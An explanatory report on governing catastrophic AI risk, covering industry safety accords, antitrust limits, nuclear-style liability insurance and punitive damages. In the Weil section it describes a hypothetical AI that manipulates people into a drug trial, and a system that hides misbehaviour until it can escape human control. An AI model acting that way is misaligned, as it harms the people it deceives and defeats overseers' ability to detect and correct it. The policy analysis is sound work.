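Google and Meta joined a voluntary accord at the White House in late September 2026. Companies agreed to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and the US government was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Independent audits are better than a promise alone, but they change a company's incentives only if failing one has consequences.

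Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a permanent body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, describes plans for SAFA to support outside testing before release, set rules for incident reports and accredit auditors. The founders had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself.

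*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority, SAFA, is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. By law, most brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a federal agency. An AI developer, however, could leave SAFA and continue selling its models unless customers, insurers or a new law required membership.

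Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to take part in SAFA's first evaluations. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA's founders will write standards that smaller competitors cannot meet.

### Anthropic acts alone

A company can also take a precaution without an agreement. Anthropic once committed to pause in some circumstances regardless of what its rivals did, but it dropped its unilateral commitments in February 2026, The Next Web reported. In the example, a company with such a commitment would test even when its rival didn't, which is the worst outcome for the company that tests.

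Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

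The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models while they wait, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

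Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to develop better ones. The group's model predicts that applying this wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A short wait can matter more than a longer delay to one training run because it applies to every new model.

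These estimates come from a model of future progress that nobody can yet check against events. They also measure only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work could make the next model harder to steal even if it arrived on the same day, and that was one of Anthropic's stated reasons for the delay.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that one company's precautions can spread through a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the example, a company acting alone would profit from testing if it attracted staff and customers worth more than $10 million. This kind of competition works better for precautions that outsiders notice and value than for expensive ones they never see.

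In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. His evidence about hiring comes from his own experience and doesn't show which effect is larger.

### When competition law forbids an agreement

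An agreement to slow down may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition.

In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies agreed to slow down and so gave subscribers less for their money. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat an essay by Amodei as the offer and other executives' supportive replies as the acceptance. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

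The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, so Anthropic's six-week delay would be lawful on their theory if Anthropic decided on it alone. They also do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their strongest evidence may be that Amodei wrote that some safety talks would need a government waiver, and two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would not wait for one. But supporting an idea in public does not necessarily mean agreeing to carry it out, and the plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement.

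The effects of an agreement depend heavily on its terms. The two developers in the example would still compete on speed if they adopted the same test but each decided when to release its model. Agreeing that neither will release before a certain date would remove that competition, but customers would wait longer.

Safety may not excuse the second kind of agreement. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. One of the unnamed experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Most of the others thought the rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation. Almost all the experts opposed a special antitrust exemption,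 but many wanted government guidance.

The Justice Department can already issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. That would reassure developers, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could stop such suits by passing an antitrust exemption, as it did when it let insurers pool claims data. AI companies have asked for one, but the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

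A government could avoid much of the legal problem by requiring the precaution. Each developer would then be obeying a law rather than an agreement with its rivals, and the law would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement. Amodei now proposes such legislation, including mandatory outside testing and a 60-to-90-day wait before developers can use a new model to help build its successors. He wants these rules in addition to liability, which he considers insufficient on its own.

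However, an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. The two governments would have much the same temptation to cheat as the two companies, but no court could readily fine them for it.

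## Nuclear accident insurance and proposals for AI catastrophes

Several proposals for insuring AI catastrophes borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law that Congress has amended several times. The act requires the owner of a large American nuclear reactor to help pay for a serious accident at anyone else's, whereas an AI developer can leave a voluntary safety agreement.

### Who pays after a reactor accident

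In the 1950s, electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. Congress offered them a bargain. Reactor owners accept all liability for radioactive harm to the public, and after a severe release they give up most of their legal defences. In return, the law caps what they can owe. According to Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the money for one accident would come from these sources:

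| Source | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Charge after the accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares | $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress approves more | Not fixed |

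The law requires owners to buy as much private insurance as the market offers. They buy it from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. When the pool raised its maximum from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, raised the requirement to match (Morgan Lewis' *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023)). A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

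Owners pay nothing towards the second layer until an accident costs more than $500 million. They then pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of harm. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the other $9.5 billion, paying $100 million per reactor. The owner of the damaged reactor therefore pays 1% of the harm for that reactor. This charge alone gives owners little reason to keep their own reactors safe, although an owner would also lose the damaged reactor. Because every owner must pay for an accident at any reactor, each has an unusually good reason to worry about the safety of the others.

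The Act only sets out how Congress would consider payments above the liability limit and doesn't specify a source for the money, so Trout and colleagues are too generous in describing the government as the third layer of the system. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar American accident would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, so more than $42 billion would depend on a vote in Congress.

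### Three Mile Island

The system's largest test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Private insurers had $140 million available. They immediately gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families returned the unspent money. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages.

A 1981 settlement provided $20 million for economic harm within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund, as InsuranceNewsNet's *In Quake's Wake, Revelations About Nuclear Insurance* reports. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. In total, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

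The system has paid claims well after a modest loss, but no American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would collect $15 billion from companies across the country.

### How the industry inspects its own plants

A presidential commission on the accident told the nuclear industry to change its attitude to safety and to police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO as a model for offshore drilling, describes an inspection that each site went through every two years:

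1. INPO assembles about 20 inspectors. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection.
2. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where it also watches staff work through simulator exercises.
3. It then takes a week or two to write and review its report. The plant has to respond with a plan to fix any problems.
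4. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. A 5 means serious operating problems and leads to a shutdown.
5. Once a year, INPO's president reveals every site's grade to the companies' chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain why on the spot.

INPO keeps the grades from the public but tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a company that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took its concerns to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

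Insurance makes it hard to avoid these inspections. Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has required at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the power companies, provides it, and NEIL's members have to join INPO. A company that left INPO would therefore risk losing cover that it legally needs.

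NEIL also promotes safety practices itself and aims to keep enough money to cover two losses at its full policy limit (Captive International, *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*). American Nuclear Insurers sends its own engineers to plants to recommend improvements and collect information for setting premiums (American Nuclear Insurers, *Engineering for Safety*).

### Did insurance make reactors safer?

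American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). A well-run plant breaks down less, so the improvement may reflect better safety. But owners had a reason to improve reliability regardless of safety, because a reactor earns money only when it is running.

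There is better evidence that insurers can tell safer plants from riskier ones. Trout reports that the insurance pool's ratings of individual plants correlate with the NRC's reports and with an INPO safety index. These correlations don't show that the resulting premiums changed what owners did.

Trout also cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer the risk insurers seemed to expect. The premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core once in 400 years of operation, while the main official study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Later experience fits it less well, because at that rate serious core damage would occur about every four years among 100 reactors, yet no American power reactor has melted down since 1979. Either reactors became much safer or the premiums overstated the danger, perhaps because insurers charge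 extra for uncertainty.

Public regulators may deserve most of the credit. The presidential commission called for strict federal standards as well as self-policing, so both kinds of oversight changed after the same accident. No state got one without the other, so researchers can't separate their effects by comparing states, as they could with Michigan's fuel tanks. The NRC also grades plants itself. Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, reports that five reactors fell into the second of five categories for 2025, which meant extra inspections.

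Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, argues instead that companies created INPO because Price-Anderson had made them each other's insurers. Sharing the cost of accidents gave them a good reason to do so, but they also faced the threat of stricter regulation. Insurers had covered reactors for two decades before Three Mile Island without creating anything like INPO.

The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it. One of its examples was coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations. Electricity companies opposed regulation of it, and the federal government accepted a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. INPO's supporters can fairly reply that it was never meant to work alone. It adds experienced operators and pressure from other chief executives,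 which a government agency would struggle to provide.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares reactor owners the full cost of the worst accidents and lowers what they spend on insurance. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of payment, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

Whether Price-Anderson helps victims depends on how much the responsible company could have paid without it. Suppose a company has $5 billion in assets and $500 million of insurance, and its reactor causes $10 billion of harm. Victims could collect at most $5.5 billion without Price-Anderson, but could eventually collect all $10 billion with it. If a company with $30 billion in assets and the same insurance caused $40 billion of harm, however, the cap would reduce victims' maximum compensation from $30.5 billion to $16.3 billion.

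Trout and colleagues point out that the system has earned the government a modest profit. That profit only partly answers the critics, because protection against a disaster is valuable even in years without one. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add in *Catastrophic Liability* that capping liability does not limit the harm itself.

### A compulsory mutual for AI developers

Trout would require a few developers of the most advanced models to insure against a short list of catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. Each policy would cover about $2 billion or more and could not exclude the listed dangers. Developers could not use a captive, an insurance company owned by its only customer. The developer would still bear the losses, so a captive would add little independent scrutiny.

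The proposal is deliberately narrow. Trout expects that if the law instead made thousands of companies buy $100 million policies for every kind of AI accident, insurers would spread their attention thinly and do little about catastrophes.

Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, while the premium for a nuclear site with one reactor is about 0.2% of its limit. Trout expects the market to fail above $500 million. He therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers don't. Trout prefers the mutual, partly because it would return its surplus to members. Developers could also lend it engineers, as power companies lend theirs to INPO.

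In the 2024 paper, Trout combines compulsory insurance with strict liability that falls only on the developer. Trout also proposes capping liability well above what the developer could pay. Bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect, so Trout argues that the cap would cost them little and make the risk easier to insure.

A mutual of AI developers would have very few members to share a loss. Five developers would each have to pay $3 billion to match the $15 billion that the nuclear industry's second layer would raise. If the accident bankrupted the developer that caused it, a fifth of the money would go unpaid.

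Competition is another obstacle. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* warned that an INPO for oil companies would raise antitrust concerns and might expose trade secrets, which are smaller problems for regulated electricity companies. AI developers compete even more directly, and few would want a rival's engineer to examine their next model. The mutual could use permanent staff instead, but it would then lose some of the expertise that makes INPO's inspections useful.

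### Catastrophe bonds

Developers or their insurers could also raise money from investors by issuing catastrophe bonds. Investors deposit money and receive high interest, but lose some or all of the deposit if a specified disaster happens. For a $100 million bond, the full $100 million stays in a trust, so payment doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

Setting aside the full amount is expensive, and such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Some researchers hope to infer from the bonds' price how likely investors think a catastrophe is. If investors wanted an extra 8% a year to risk their whole deposit, they would presumably put the yearly chance at no more than 8%. But Trout and colleagues note that investors know far less about advanced models than developers do. Someone would still have to test the models before the price could be a useful guide to the risk.

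### What happened to terrorism insurance after 2001

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, much like today's silent cover for AI agents. The attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion. Insurers and reinsurers then quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Trout reports that the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

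Businesses far from the attacks suffered as well. Many bank loans required insurance that borrowers could no longer buy, which halted large construction projects and grounded commercial flights. In 2002 Congress created a backstop that shares the cost of major terrorist attacks with insurers, and private cover returned.

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster could cause a similar freeze. They suggest that $100 billion of direct damage might erase several trillion dollars of economic output, partly because the American economy depends heavily on AI investment. The September 11 attacks give limited support for a multiple that large. By their own figures, the total cost of the attacks was less than three times the direct loss of life and property, and they attribute most of that total to public fear rather than missing insurance. Insurers are also already excluding AI from their policies,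 so fewer companies would suddenly lose cover after a catastrophe, but victims would have less insurance to claim on.

A government backstop can encourage carelessness. The terrorism programme is a pure subsidy, and there is evidence that it has created moral hazard. For AI, Trout and colleagues propose that insurers and developers pay first and the government cover only the excess. In exchange, the government could charge premiums and demand better security. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private tester could produce.

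### Punitive damages for near misses

A cap and a backstop both limit what a developer pays. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil argues instead that developers should pay more, and sooner. He wants courts to hold them strictly liable and to add punitive damages when a small accident reveals the risk of a catastrophe too large to insure. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Damages can compensate the victims for their injuries, but the deceit suggests that a more capable system could do far worse.

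Suppose a developer's system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion, which leaves $990 billion that no court could collect. Suppose also that 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe, each causing $5 million in injuries to people. A court that spread the $990 billion over those near misses would add $990 million in punitive damages to each one.

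Now suppose a precaution costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of both near misses and catastrophes.

| | No punitive damages | 1,000 near misses per catastrophe | 10 near misses per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a near miss | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Punitive damages needed for each | None | $990 million | $99 billion |
| Total that victims could collect for each | $5 million | $995 million | $10 billion |
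| Developer's expected cost per year | $1.5 million | $100.5 million | $11 million |
| Yearly saving from the precaution | $0.75 million | About $50 million | $5.5 million |
| Worth $20 million? | No | Yes | No |

The expected cost includes the $10 billion that the developer and its insurers would pay after a catastrophe. The precaution is worth its price only if punitive damages are available and near misses are common, because when near misses are rare, the punitive award would be far more than anyone could pay. Weil accepts this limit and illustrates it with the same two ratios, 1,000 to 1 and 10 to 1.

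This would address the main weakness of liability in the Hugging Face case, where a few million dollars of compensation would hardly have influenced OpenAI. But a court would have to estimate how likely a much worse attack had been, and Weil acknowledges that researchers still need to develop methods for this.

American law also limits punitive damages. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a jury awarded $5 billion, which the Supreme Court reduced to $507.5 million. The Court has said in other cases that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation. On that basis, a near miss that caused $5 million in harm would support about $45 million, not $990 million. Judges can sometimes consider the harm that could have happened, which would help Weil's argument, but the gap is very large.

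The damages could also reward the wrong precaution. In the example, a developer that prevented every near miss but left the risk of catastrophe unchanged would save $99.5 million a year. It might do this by training its systems not to misbehave in small, visible ways. Weil notes that a more aware system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, and so produce no near misses for a court to punish.

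The proposals differ on the purpose of liability. Weil thinks a Price-Anderson cap makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims. Trout and colleagues, who include Weil, list limits on punitive damages as one way to make AI liability easier to insure, but acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether this would benefit society.

### How AI differs from nuclear power

| | American nuclear power | Advanced AI |
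|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 95 reactors; 26 companies at the time of the oil spill commission's study | Three developers supply most models, but a great many companies deploy them |
| Liability law | Owner liable, with few defences and a cap | Mostly negligence, with few precedents and no general cap |
| Knowledge of failures | Engineers can trace how a core might melt | Causes and likelihood of catastrophe are much less clear |
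| Speed of change | First overhaul of the licensing rules since 1989 came in March 2026 | New models every few months |
| Worst case | Fukushima cost more than $90 billion | Possibly trillions of dollars, or human extinction |

Because there are only a few leading AI developers, they are easier to inspect, but losses are harder to share among them. INPO had to visit 66 sites, whereas an AI inspectorate could keep permanent staff at each developer. Its inspectors would still miss much of the danger from agents, because deployers decide what an agent can access.

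The difference in liability law is the easiest to change, since Congress could make developers strictly liable, as the draft CLAIM Act would.

Uncertainty about how AI might fail is a greater problem. A nuclear inspector knows which pumps and valves keep a core cool. Weil argues that no rules short of a ban could currently make the most advanced AI safe, and a mutual's inspectors would know little more than a regulator about what to look for.

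Nuclear regulation has changed slowly, partly because reactors have. AI changes faster, so an inspection every two years would be out of date long before the next one. Strict oversight can also hold back an industry. The old licensing process brought only two reactors into operation in nearly 40 years, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*. Weil blames the combination of capped liability and prescriptive rules for almost entirely stifling nuclear power.

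### Harm that leaves nobody to pay

Compensation requires a surviving victim, a working court and someone able to pay. A catastrophe that bankrupted the developer, its insurers and the rest of the industry would leave victims dependent on the government. If it also destroyed the government, or killed everyone, no one would be compensated.

An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent human extinction. If it has sold a $2 billion policy, reducing the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 0.5% saves it an average of $10 million a year in claims. Reducing the chance of extinction by the same amount saves it nothing, because nobody would be left to claim. An accurate premium would therefore include no charge for extinction, even though it is the worst outcome.

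Punitive damages can address some of this risk, because courts would impose them after smaller accidents. A government could also charge developers a yearly fee for the risk before any catastrophe occurred. Both require estimating the chance of something that has never happened, and both help only if they persuade developers to prevent it. If near misses prove rare, Weil would consider requiring developers to get government approval, as drug companies must before selling a new medicine.
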